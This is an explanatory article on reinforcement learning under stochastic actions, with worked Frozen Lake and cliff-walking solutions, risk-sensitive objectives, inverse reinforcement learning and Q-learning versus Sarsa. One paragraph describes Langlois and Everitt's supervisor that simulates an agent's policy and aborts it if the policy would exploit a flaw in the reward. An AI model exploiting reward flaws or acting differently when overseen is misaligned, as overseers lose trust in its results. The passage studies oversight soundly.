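# Stochastic environments and the gap between intended and realised actions in reinforcement learning agents

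## Where an agent's choice and its result come apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns to favour actions that tend to bring more reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play video games, controllers for robots, and language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

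In most real problems, unlike the simplest ones, an action can have more than one result. A wheel slips, another driver pulls out, or a camera misses the kerb, and the agent's choice doesn't have the intended result. An agent trained without such events may learn behaviour that works only when nothing goes wrong. If training includes them, the agent has to work out how much of a bad result came from its choice and how much from luck.

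### A small board

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence has a simple example, which the online notes *MDP* work through in code. The board has four columns and three rows, and a wall fills the second square of the middle row. The game ends with a reward of +1 if the agent enters the top right corner, or −1 if it enters the square beneath. Every other move gives a reward of −0.04. The agent can try to go up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise moves at right angles to that direction, with probability 0.1 for each side. A move into the wall or off the board leaves it where it was. Boards like this are common in introductory courses (Frozen Lake, where the agent slips on ice, is another). They teach early on that actions "do not always go as planned", as Fox tells students at the University of Washington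 in *Markov Decision Processes*.

The state, s, is the square the agent stands on. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. For example, "go up in the left column and right along the top row" is part of a policy. The transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), are the chances of each next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, then the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process, or MDP.

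Rewards arrive step by step, so the agent needs a way to add them up. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and gives the agent a reason to hurry. From the bottom left corner, the shortest route to the prize takes five moves: four that cost 0.04 each and a fifth that earns +1. The return is 0.84 without discounting (γ = 1) and about 0.52 with γ = 0.9. That assumes every move works. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is why the agent's aim has to be the highest expected return, an average over what might happen.

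The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and then following a given policy. Take the square just left of the +1, and a policy that goes right from there and up from the square beneath it. Without discounting, the Q-value of going right is

Q = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.04 + 0.958) + 0.1 × (−0.04 + 0.700) ≈ 0.958

The agent reaches the goal eight times in ten. One time in ten it bumps against the top edge and stays in a square worth 0.958. This equals the result of the sum because the agent tries again from the same square. One time in ten it slips down to a square worth 0.700, next to the −1. If every move worked, the Q-value would be 1. Unreliable movement lowers it by about 0.04, even though the agent is next to the goal and makes the right choice.

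### One step, slowly

The agent receives an observation, and its policy selects the intended action, a. A motor, game console or other machinery then carries out the realised action, ã, which may differ from a. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation. Things can go wrong at several of these steps.

The action channel turns an intended action into a realised one. It is written C(ã|s,a), the probability that an agent in state s carries out ã after choosing a. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists actuator noise, limited power and actuator failure as real-world reasons for a mismatch between the two actions. Timing can also cause a mismatch. *SmoothRL* (2026) considers robots that keep moving while the policy computes its next batch of actions, so the robot's movement may be a blend of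 batches rather than what the policy last issued. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, a common model of the channel adds random noise and then clips the result to the allowed range. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ã = clip(a + ε, −1, 1), with ε drawn afresh from a bell curve at every step.

An action can have more than one result even when it is carried out exactly as chosen. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark of deliberately unpredictable Atari games, gives an example from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks. In its version, the paddle moves exactly as commanded, but the ball has a 0.15 chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it. Murphy's overview writes the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a random input, s′ = M(s, a,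 ε), where ε stands for everything that the state and action don't determine. P(s′|s,a) is then the probability of drawing an ε that leads to s′.

Under partial observability, the agent's observation does not determine the true state. For example, two corridors may look the same from the inside but require different turns. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to an MDP the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has to act on a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states it may be in.

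A fourth source is that the transition probabilities may change over time, which cannot be detected from a single step. Floors wear smooth, batteries age, and traffic differs between Sunday and Monday. A policy that fits last month's probabilities can be wrong today even if the agent learned it correctly.

### Folding the channel into the environment

For many purposes the agent need not know whether its steering or the ground is to blame. What it needs is the chance of each next state given the action it chose, and that comes from averaging over everything the channel might do:

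P_eff(s′|s,a) = Σ_ã C(ã|s,a) · P(s′|s,ã)

Suppose an agent at a junction can choose Left or Right. If it really goes Right, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8; if it really goes Left, with probability 0.3. The steering is faulty, and one time in ten it sends the agent the other way. Then

P_eff(goal|Right) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

P_eff(goal|Left) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35

With sound steering, the right choice made a difference of 50 percentage points, and now it makes a difference of 40. In general, a fault rate of ε multiplies the difference by 1 − 2ε, so at a rate of one half the agent's choice doesn't affect the odds. Barsainyan and colleagues measure this loss of control by the mutual information between intended and realised actions, which falls to zero when the command doesn't help predict the movement.

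If the reward depends on the realised action, the same averaging applies to the reward. The agent then has an ordinary MDP in its intended actions, and every standard method works on it. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that, for simulated robots, noise that enters at execution makes the transitions random. The 0.8 in Russell and Norvig's grid could reflect either an agent that executes its moves unreliably or an environment that randomly alters their results.

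The folding loses information, because a learner that sees only its own commands and the states that follow cannot tell the faulty junction from one with perfect steering and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.35. The learner doesn't need this distinction to pick the better action there, but an engineer deciding whether to repair the steering does, as does anyone who wants to move the policy to a machine whose steering works.

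The formula also requires the channel's probabilities to be fixed once the state and the chosen action are known. Sticky actions break this condition. Suppose that, one time in four, the steering repeats whatever it did last. An agent that picks Right just after going Right will certainly go Right, and reaches the goal with probability 0.8. If it has just gone Left, the probability is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. The state and the choice are the same in both cases, so no single P_eff covers them. An easy fix is to include the last realised action in the state. The folding then works on the enlarged state, provided that the agent can keep track of what it last did. If it can't, it is again acting on an incomplete view.

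A channel that depends on the whole policy is much harder to deal with. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes a supervisor that runs an agent's policy in a simulation before the agent does a real task. If the policy would exploit a flaw in the reward there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an instruction to abort. Two agents could therefore choose the same action in the same real state, and the supervisor could stop only one of them because of what each would have done in the simulation. Adding a record of recent actions to the state doesn't fix this. The state would have to include the policy itself, which is what the agent is trying to choose. Standard methods improve a policy by comparing actions in one state while holding the environment fixed, but here changing the policy in one state can alter the consequences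 of acting in another.

Langlois and Everitt therefore define a wider model, the modified-action MDP, in which the probability of the realised action may depend on the state and on the entire policy. They conclude that one can treat the alteration as part of the transitions only when it depends only on what the policy prescribes in the current state. A stochastic policy prescribes a probability for each action. A safety filter that removes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest is an example. To treat this filter as part of the transitions, one may have to define the agent's "action" as the full set of probabilities, whereas Left or Right was enough in the junction example.

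### A map of the sources

Folding hides where the randomness came from, so people who build or test agents often want to keep the sources separate. Barsainyan and colleagues sort them into five types, numbered so that related types are grouped together.

| Type in STORI | Where the trouble enters | Example from Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| 1: action-dependent | Between the intended and the realised action | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one |
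| 2.1: random events | In the environment, whatever the agent does | The ball bounces off a block without destroying it |
| 2.2: concept drift | In the transition probabilities, which change over time | The game gets harder as the player advances |
| 3.1: representation | In the agent's reading of an observation that contains nearly all it needs | The agent gets the screen image in place of the game's internal variables |
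| 3.2: missing variables | In the observation, which lacks part of the state | The ball is invisible over part of the screen |

The table follows the path of a single step quite closely, and it usefully divides the agent's incomplete view into two types. The agent could overcome type 3.1 by reading the image better, but type 3.2 requires it to remember earlier images because the current one doesn't contain enough information.

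*STORI* gives the formula C(ã|a) = (1 − α)·1[ã = a] + α·u(ã) for sticky actions, where the bracket equals 1 when the two actions match and u(ã) is the probability of drawing ã at random from the available actions. The accompanying text correctly describes sticky actions as repeating the previous action, but the formula describes random replacement, since it doesn't include the previous action. The difference matters because random replacement can be folded into the transition probabilities without changing the state, while repetition requires adding the previous action to the state. The random draw can also return the intended action, so with α = 0.3 and every action equally likely, the realised action differs from the intended one 22.5% of the time in a game with four actions and about 28% in a game with eighteen.

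Type 2.2 is less distinct in practice than in the table. Its definition concerns changing transition probabilities, but all four of the benchmark's games change partway through an episode by switching to a version that hides something from the agent.

An interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) about a textbook on decision-making algorithms divides uncertainty differently, into uncertainty about the effects of one's actions, the state of the environment, one's model of how the world works, and how others will respond. *STORI* has no category for the last of these. Other drivers, for example, react to what a car does, so they don't fit well among events that are independent of the agent. If they also learn from experience, their behaviour changes over time, which adds drift.

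### What more data can remove

An agent's uncertainty about its model is different from randomness in the environment, such as a slippery floor. The first is usually called epistemic uncertainty and comes from the limited information the agent has gathered so far. The second gives rise to aleatoric uncertainty, which *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to irreducible randomness in the environment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of an agent that has to play an arcade game unknown to its designer. The agent's uncertainty about the rules is epistemic. If the game turns out to be Tetris, uncertainty about the shape of the next falling piece is aleatoric, because it remains even for a player who knows the rules.

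*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) makes the same distinction with a coin, since repeated flips reveal its bias but do not make the next flip predictable. In the gridworld, an agent that does not know the 0.8 success probability can estimate it by counting how often its moves work. The estimate's typical error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04 after 100 moves and 0.004 after 10,000, but the next move still has a one in five chance of failing.

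An ordinary MDP does not record how much data supports its transition probabilities. A probability of 0.8 looks the same whether it was estimated from ten moves or ten thousand. This helps illustrate why Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, hold that MDPs capture aleatoric uncertainty well enough but do not account for epistemic uncertainty robustly.

The border between randomness and ignorance also depends on what the agent measures. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of predicting how far different cars travel on a highway in a fixed time, without data on their speed. The distances look random, and more data of the same sort will not help. Adding speed to the data removes much of this apparent randomness, because it came from not knowing the speeds.

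In Barsainyan and colleagues' formula, the variance of the outcome, given an observation and an action, is the average variance within each state the agent might be in plus the variance between those states' average outcomes. Suppose that half the squares on a board have ice that the agent cannot see. Moves always work on dry squares and work with probability 0.6 on icy ones, so the agent finds that moves work 80% of the time, as on Russell and Norvig's board. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The part within states is the average of 0 (dry) and 0.24 (icy), which is 0.12. The remaining 0.04, a quarter of the total, comes only from not seeing the ice, so a sensor that detected ice would remove it but counting more moves would not.

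## How slippery ground changes the best policy

An agent that knows exactly how often its moves fail still has to decide how to act. Frozen Lake, the icy board from introductory courses, is small enough to solve by hand. Most of the commands in its best policy point into a wall and one points into a hole, which looks wrong at first.

### Three directions out of four

Gymnasium is a free library of test environments for reinforcement learning. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, the agent crosses a lake of four rows and four columns, from the top left corner to the bottom right. With the cells numbered by row, the map looks like this:

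| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (goal) |

Entering the goal earns +1 and ends the game. Falling into a hole also ends the game but earns nothing, and moving across the ice has no penalty. The agent's intended action is to go left, down, right or up. It is equally likely to move in the intended direction or in either of the two perpendicular directions, and it never moves in the opposite direction. If a move would take it off the board, it stays where it is.

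Whatever the agent commands, three of the four directions are equally likely, so the command's main effect is to rule out the opposite direction. Cell 4 has a hole on its right. Commanding right, up or down there carries a one in three chance of falling in, so trying to walk past the hole is as dangerous as walking straight towards it. Commanding left carries no risk, because the agent either bumps into the wall and stays put, slides up to cell 0, or slides down to cell 8, which is closer to the goal.

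When the agent is beside a single hole, the best command is to move directly away from it, even into a wall. Cell 6 has a hole on its left and another on its right, so the safest command there is to move towards one of them. Commanding left rules out the hole on the right and leaves a one-third risk of falling, whereas commanding up or down leaves both holes possible and raises the risk to two thirds.

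This effect is extreme because the three possible directions are equally likely. Gymnasium lets users set how often a move succeeds, and at 3/4 each perpendicular direction has a chance of 1/8. Heading away from a hole is still safe, but at cell 4 the agent waits longer to slide down. At cell 6, commanding left now ends in a hole three times in four, while commanding down does so only one time in four, so left is no longer best.

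### Solving the map

The exclusion rule settles seven of the eleven cells where the agent acts, because each of the seven is beside exactly one hole. For the others it helps to know how much each cell is worth. Let V∗(s) be the highest expected return the agent can get from state s. In the 1950s Richard Bellman found that these values satisfy an equation linking each state to the ones that can follow it:

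V∗(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · [r(s,a,s′) + γV∗(s′)]

Here r(s,a,s′) is the reward for the move, and max_a means the agent takes the action with the largest sum. This is the Bellman optimality equation. A state's value is the average return from the best first action, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards.

With no discount (γ = 1) and no limit on the number of moves, the value of a cell on the lake is the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from it. The value of an action is then the average value of the three places where the agent may land, with the goal counted as 1 and a hole as 0.

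The agent can cross the top row and the left column without any danger. It commands up in cells 1, 2, 3 and 8 and left in cells 0 and 4, and wanders until a slide takes it from cell 8 to cell 9. Waiting is free, so all six cells are worth the same as cell 9. Call that value v. The remaining cells give five equations:

- Cell 9, commanding down: v = (V₁₃ + v + V₁₀)/3
- Cell 10, commanding left: V₁₀ = (v + V₆ + V₁₄)/3
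- Cell 13, commanding right: V₁₃ = (V₁₄ + v + V₁₃)/3
- Cell 14, commanding down: V₁₄ = (V₁₄ + V₁₃ + 1)/3
- Cell 6, commanding left: V₆ = (0 + v + V₁₀)/3

The equations for cells 13 and 14 give V₁₃ = (1 + 2v)/3 and V₁₄ = (2 + v)/3. The equation for cell 9 then gives V₁₀ = (4v − 1)/3, and the equation for cell 10 gives V₆ = (8v − 5)/3. Substituting these into the equation for cell 6 gives 17v = 14.

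The best policy reaches the goal from the start with probability 14/17, or 82.4%. The probability is 9/17 from cell 6, 13/17 from cell 10, 15/17 from cell 13 and 16/17 from cell 14. Trying the alternatives in each cell confirms that the policy's commands are the best ones. In cell 14, for example, down gives 48/51, while right, the obvious command because it points towards the goal, gives (1 + V₁₀ + V₁₄)/3 = 46/51. Both commands move the agent to the goal one time in three, but only right can also slide it up to cell 10.

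Cell 10 is more dangerous than it looks because the agent can slip from it into cell 6. Left is the only command in cell 10 with no immediate risk of a fall, but it moves the agent up into cell 6 one time in three. Cell 6 is the only cell where every command risks a fall, and every fall under the best policy starts there. Since 3/17 of games end in a hole and one in three visits to cell 6 ends in a fall, the agent visits cell 6 an average of 9/17 times per game.

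On a larger map, a computer finds the values by value iteration, which starts them all at zero and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. PyCubeAI's *Value iteration on FrozenLake-v0 (Python)* runs this method on this lake without a discount. After 591 rounds, it prints the commands used above, with left and right tied at cell 6.

Starting the values at zero matters when there is no discount. An agent that commands up everywhere in the top row stays there forever and never falls in. The equation does not distinguish this from reaching the goal later, so it also has false solutions in which the top row is worth more than 14/17. Starting from zero avoids them because each value after k rounds is the best chance of reaching the goal within k moves, which can only rise towards the true answer.

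The standard game stops after 100 moves, and the cautious commands take time. In a GitHub change request from March 2021, *FrozenLake* (2021), Zhiqing Xiao calculated that this limit lowers the best possible success rate to about 74%. Until then, the library had set its threshold for good performance at 78%, which no agent could reach on average. On the larger eight-by-eight map, the threshold was 99% and the best possible rate was about 91%.

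### A dry-ice policy on slippery ice

When the ice is not slippery, the agent always moves as commanded, so it should take a shortest path. One such policy commands right in cells 1, 8, 13 and 14, left in cell 3, and down in cells 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10. It reaches the goal from the start in six moves.

To find its success rate on slippery ice, write W for the chance of reaching the goal under these fixed commands. The agent no longer picks the best command, so Bellman's equation loses its maximum and only the averaging remains. Near the goal, the equations are:

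- Cell 14, commanding right: W₁₄ = (1 + W₁₀ + W₁₄)/3
- Cell 13, commanding right: W₁₃ = (W₁₄ + W₉ + W₁₃)/3
- Cell 10, commanding down: W₁₀ = (W₁₄ + W₉ + 0)/3
- Cell 9, commanding down: W₉ = (W₁₃ + W₈ + W₁₀)/3
- Cell 8, commanding right: W₈ = (W₉ + W₄ + 0)/3
- Cell 4, commanding down: W₄ = (W₈ + W₄ + 0)/3

The zeros represent holes that the best policy would have excluded. The last two equations give W₈ = (2/5)W₉ and W₄ = (1/5)W₉, so the chance falls by at least half with each step back from cell 9. Solving all six equations gives W₁₀ = 13/40, W₉ = 5/16, W₈ = 1/8 and W₄ = 1/16.

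A slide to the right at the start takes the agent to cell 1, so the other side of the lake matters too. Cell 6 is worth W₁₀/3 = 13/120, because both slides from it end in holes. In the top row, W₂ = W₆/2 and W₁ = W₂/2 = 13/480. At the start, W₀ = (W₄ + W₀ + W₁)/3, which gives

W₀ = (1/16 + 13/480)/2 = 43/960 ≈ 4.5%

The same agent that always succeeds on dry ice now fails more than 95% of the time. The two policies compare as follows, cell by cell:

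| Cell | Best command on slippery ice | Chance of goal | Shortest-path command | Chance of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 82.4% | down | 4.5% |
| 1 | up | 82.4% | right | 2.7% |
| 2 | up | 82.4% | down | 5.4% |
| 3 | up | 82.4% | left | 2.7% |
| 4 | left | 82.4% | down | 6.3% |
| 6 | left or right | 52.9% | down | 10.8% |
| 8 | up | 82.4% | right | 12.5% |
| 9 | down | 82.4% | down | 31.3% |
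| 10 | left | 76.5% | down | 32.5% |
| 13 | right | 88.2% | right | 48.8% |
| 14 | down | 94.1% | right | 66.3% |

The success rate depends on which shortest-path policy the agent follows. In two cells, the agent has a choice of shortest moves. At the start, the choice makes no difference because down and right lead to the same three cells with the same chances. At cell 9, commanding right instead of down exposes the agent to the hole above and lowers the success rate to 3/80, or 3.75%.

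In Dive into Deep Learning's online textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming*, about a third of the falls start from cell 4, which is on the planned route, and another third from cell 1, which is not. Both cells border the hole at cell 5. A slide at the start can carry the agent to cell 1, where the shortest-path command, right, can slide it down into the hole. A policy for slippery ice therefore needs a good command for every cell the agent might reach, including cells off its planned route.

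The same thing happens on a much larger lake with continuous movement. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a field of 36 by 36 cells, about a third of them holes, in which the agent's push turns by 90 degrees with probability 0.3. A planner finds the shortest path without accounting for slips, and a controller steers the agent back towards that path whenever it drifts off. With this controller, the agent never reaches the goal. When the path passes close to the corners of holes, a single slip can end the game before the controller can correct it.

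### A slippery-ice policy on dry ice

It is tempting to conclude that an agent should always prepare for slippery ice, just in case. But the reverse transfer fails even more completely. With a discount of 0.99, the values of cells 0, 1 and 4 on slippery ice are 0.542, 0.499 and 0.558. Each command at the start leads to a mixture of these cells:

- Left: 0.99 × (0.542 + 0.542 + 0.558)/3 ≈ 0.542
- Down or right: 0.99 × (0.558 + 0.542 + 0.499)/3 ≈ 0.528
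- Up: 0.99 × (0.542 + 0.542 + 0.499)/3 ≈ 0.522

Left is best because it excludes cell 1. From there the safe way on leads back through the start, and a discount makes the lost time costly. (Without a discount, cells 0, 1 and 4 have the same value, and the equation gives a four-way tie.)

When the ice isn't slippery, the agent commands left at the start, bumps into the wall, and stays where it is. It repeats this every step, so its success rate is zero.

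Starting the slippery-ice policy in another cell doesn't help. In cells 1 to 4 it also pushes against a wall forever, and from cell 8 it moves up to cell 4 and gets stuck there. From cell 6 it walks into the hole on its left. From cells 9, 10 and 13 it reaches cell 14, right beside the goal, then keeps pushing down against the bottom edge. All of these commands relied on a slide to move the agent in a useful direction. Neither policy is a safe default for a designer who doesn't know how slippery the ice is, though the shortest-path policy still reaches the goal 4.5% of the time on slippery ice.

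### When a detour pays

Caution usually costs time, so the best policy also depends on how much the agent loses by being late. Suppose that a short route to a reward includes three steps beside a cliff, and that on each of them the agent slips sideways over the edge with probability p. A fall ends the attempt and earns nothing. A safe detour takes four steps longer. With a discount of 0.99 and no slips on the detour, the two routes have equal expected returns when

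(1 − p)³ = 0.99⁴

which gives p = 1 − 0.99^(4/3) ≈ 1.3%. If p is 1%, the agent keeps 97.0% of the reward's value on the short route and 96.1% on the detour, so it should walk along the cliff. If p is 2%, the short route keeps only 94.1%, and the detour is better. A change of one percentage point in how slippery the ground is can therefore send the agent along an entirely different route.

The discount factor matters just as much. The break-even slip probability is 6.6% at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.13% at 0.999. Without discounting, any chance of a fall makes the detour better. If falling carries a penalty as large as the reward for reaching the goal, the break-even probability at 0.99 is roughly halved.

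The agent faces a similar choice at cell 2 of the lake. Commanding up is safe, but may slide the agent into cell 3, a corner it then has to leave. Commanding left avoids the corner but risks a slide down to cell 6. Up is better at a discount of 0.99, but left is better at 0.95, the discount used in Dive into Deep Learning, and the chance of ever reaching the goal falls from 82.4% to 78.0%. People often choose a discount for convenience, since value iteration needs fewer rounds when it is lower, and may not notice that a lower discount also makes the agent take more risk.

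A penalty for every step has a similar effect. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives the best policies on Russell and Norvig's board for different penalties. When the penalty is below about 0.022, the agent takes no risk. In the square beside the −1, it pushes against the inner wall until a slip takes it up or down, which needs five moves on average. At the usual penalty of 0.04, it goes up from that square and accepts a one in ten chance of slipping into the −1, but from the start it still takes the route that avoids the square. Between 0.085 and 0.428, it takes the shortest way from the bottom row, past the −1. Above about 1.63, the penalty is so large that the agent heads for the −1 from several squares because that is the nearest exit.

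### Expected return and risk

These agents avoid holes and cliffs only because a fall lowers the average return. Maximising expected return does not take account of variance, which measures how far results spread around their average. Suppose one route always gives a return of 0.5, and another gives 1 or 0 with equal chances. The variance is 0 on the first route and 0.25 on the second, but both have an expected return of 0.5. Bellman's equation uses only the average over the next states, so it gives both routes the same value.

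Low variance isn't a good aim by itself. Without discounting, a game of Frozen Lake returns 1 or 0, so the variance is v(1 − v), where v is the success rate. The variance is about 0.145 for the best policy and 0.043 for the shortest-path policy, whose returns are more predictable because it nearly always fails.

When a bad result would be hard to bear, a designer can change the objective. A common choice is exponential utility, which scores a policy by −(1/θ) · ln E[exp(−θG)], where G is the return, E is the average and ln is the natural logarithm. The exponential gives low returns more weight, and a larger θ makes the agent more cautious. With θ = 2, the route that always gives 0.5 scores 0.5, while the gamble between 1 and 0 scores 0.28. As θ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary expected return.

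*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) applies a step-by-step version of this score to a slippery cliff. (In the better-known cliff comparison of the learning methods Q-learning and Sarsa, the falls come from the agent's own exploration.) Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall a penalty of 30. Moves fail 2% of the time in the row beside the cliff, 80% in the next row and never in the top row. In ten training runs, a learner that maximised expected return favoured the row beside the cliff. Learners with θ = 10 favoured safer routes further from the cliff. With θ = 0.0001, the simpler of the two risk-sensitive methods behaved much like the expected-return learner. The slips and rewards were the same throughout, so the change of route came from the objective alone.

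*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) reports how often an agent falls off a cliff when it maximises expected return. In the paper's environment, where a fall gives a reward of −0.5, this policy falls in about 4.5% of attempts. Its median return is 0.76, but the worst 5% of attempts average −0.43. More cautious policies walk further from the edge. At the most risk-averse setting, the agent stays away from the cliff and doesn't try to reach the goal, much as an agent on Frozen Lake could avoid every hole by staying in the top row.

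### Reading an aim from commands

Every command the agent gives in Frozen Lake serves its aim of reaching the goal. But an observer who thinks the ice isn't slippery will probably conclude, on seeing the agent push left at the start, that it is trying to stay where it is. At cell 6, it will seem to be trying to fall into a hole.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to make such inferences by calculating the reward from the behaviour. This requires an assumption about how the two are related, commonly that the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), so that better actions are more likely and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose the observer sees only the commands, assumes the ice is dry, and uses β = 100 and a discount of 0.99. If the agent wants the goal, down and right are worth 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, while left and up waste a move and are worth 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941. The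 chance of commanding left is then about 0.14. If the agent wants to stay at the start, left and up are equally good, and the chance is about 0.5. Each command to go left therefore multiplies the odds in favour of staying by 3.6, and five of them multiply the odds by about 600. On slippery ice, about one game in five starts with at least five such commands in a row. More observations would make this observer more certain of the wrong answer.

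An agent may take the shortest path across the ice because it wrongly believes the ice isn't slippery. An observer who knows better sees it repeatedly walk past holes and fall in, and may conclude that it doesn't mind falling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) therefore treats three things as unknown: the agent's reward, the real transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities the agent believes in. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) tests whether it helps to distinguish the real dynamics from the believed ones. When people gave demonstrations while misunderstanding how their actions worked, a standard method that assumed they knew the real dynamics inferred the wrong rewards. The same method recovered accurate rewards once it used an estimate of what the people believed.

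Better assumptions help, but Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a very slight mistake about how behaviour follows from reward can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their result doesn't show how often this happens, but the cliff example suggests that ordinary cases are also ambiguous. An agent that takes the detour may expect slips more than 1.3% of the time. It may instead expect fewer slips and dislike risk, or discount the future less than the observer assumes. All three agents give the same commands, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them on that one route.

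## Whether the learner records the action it chose or the one carried out

The best policies for Frozen Lake came from known transition probabilities. Most agents have to learn from experience instead, with each step recorded as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When the intended and realised actions differ, the designer has to decide which one to record, and that decision alone can change what the agent learns to do.

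Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Command A gives a reward of 10 if the machinery carries it out, but half the time a fault substitutes C, which gives −10. Command B always works and gives 6. A learner that records realised actions attributes the rewards of 10 to A and those of −10 to C. It values A at 10, B at 6 and C at −10, so it chooses A and receives 0 on average. More data won't help, because all three values are already correct for the actions carried out. A learner that records intended actions attributes both results to A, values it at 0, and chooses B, receiving 6.

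Programmers often settle this question by default. A fault in the machinery happens outside the agent's program, so the program stores the action it commanded. A standard learner on Frozen Lake does the same, which lets it learn the effects of slipping. But when the program itself makes a random move to explore, it usually stores that move.

### Two update rules

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, and Sarsa are two of the basic methods for learning Q-values. Both keep an estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action, and after every step they move that estimate part of the way towards a target:

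| Method | Update after action a leads from s to s′ with reward r |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η · [r + γ · max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)] |
| Sarsa | Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η · [r + γ · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)] |

The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If the estimate is 5, the target is 8 and η is 0.1, the new estimate is 5.3. The only difference between the methods is in the target. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action in the next state. Sarsa uses a′, the action that the agent takes there. (The name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.)

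Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including any random moves. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one, such as a policy that sometimes explores.

An altered action can therefore affect learning in two places. The action a in Q(s,a) determines which command or movement gets credit for the current step. The next action in the target determines whether the learned value accounts for later alterations. The example with A, B and C had no later step, so only the recorded action mattered. In the next example, both learners record the actions carried out, and the difference in what they learn comes entirely from the target.

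### Walking beside a cliff

Cliff walking is a textbook task for comparing the two methods. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four rows and twelve columns, and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Stepping onto the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and every other move gives −1. Moves always work as commanded, and rewards are not discounted.

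The agent explores with an ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The ground isn't slippery, so the gap between the action the agent estimates to be best and the one it carries out comes from exploration.

Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. While both methods are still exploring, Sarsa earns about −25 per episode and Q-learning about −50.

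The agent moves at random 10% of the time, and one random move in four goes towards the cliff, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling on each exposed square. The edge route has 11 such squares, counting the start, where a random move to the right goes over the edge. The chance of passing all of them is 0.975¹¹, or about 76%. Roughly one attempt in four therefore ends in a fall, with a penalty of 100, whereas moving one row further from the cliff adds only two moves.

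Suppose the agent steps onto a square beside the cliff, 11 moves from the goal, and its estimates are correct for an agent that never explores. Q-learning's target for this step is −1 − 11 = −12, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa's target is also −12 if the agent goes right next. If a random move takes it over the edge, Sarsa's target is −1 − 113 = −114, because the agent loses 100 and then has 13 moves to make from the start. Over many visits, these occasional low targets make Sarsa's estimates for the edge much lower than Q-learning's.

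Q-learning's route is better once exploration stops, while Sarsa's is better if the agent keeps making random moves. Both methods find Q-learning's route if exploration gradually falls to zero.

### When the two records agree

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, treat exploration as a property of the environment. They distinguish the action the agent chose from the action it applied after the random draw, and consider learning from either one. In both cases they look for the policy that does best given that exploration will continue.

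With an exploration rate of ε, they prove that the two kinds of Q-value are related by

Q_chosen(s,a) = (1 − ε) · Q_applied(s,a) + f(s)

where f(s) depends on the state but not on the action. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same amount doesn't change which is highest, so both records lead to the same best action. This requires a target that allows for exploration in later steps, which Q-learning's usual target does not.

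It also requires the random replacement to be the same whatever the agent chose. In the opening example, the fault affected only A. If it instead replaced every command with C half the time, the intended-action values would be 0 for A and −2 for B, each equal to half the realised-action value, minus 5. A would then be the best choice under either record. In the original example, the best choice differed between the records because choosing B avoided the fault.

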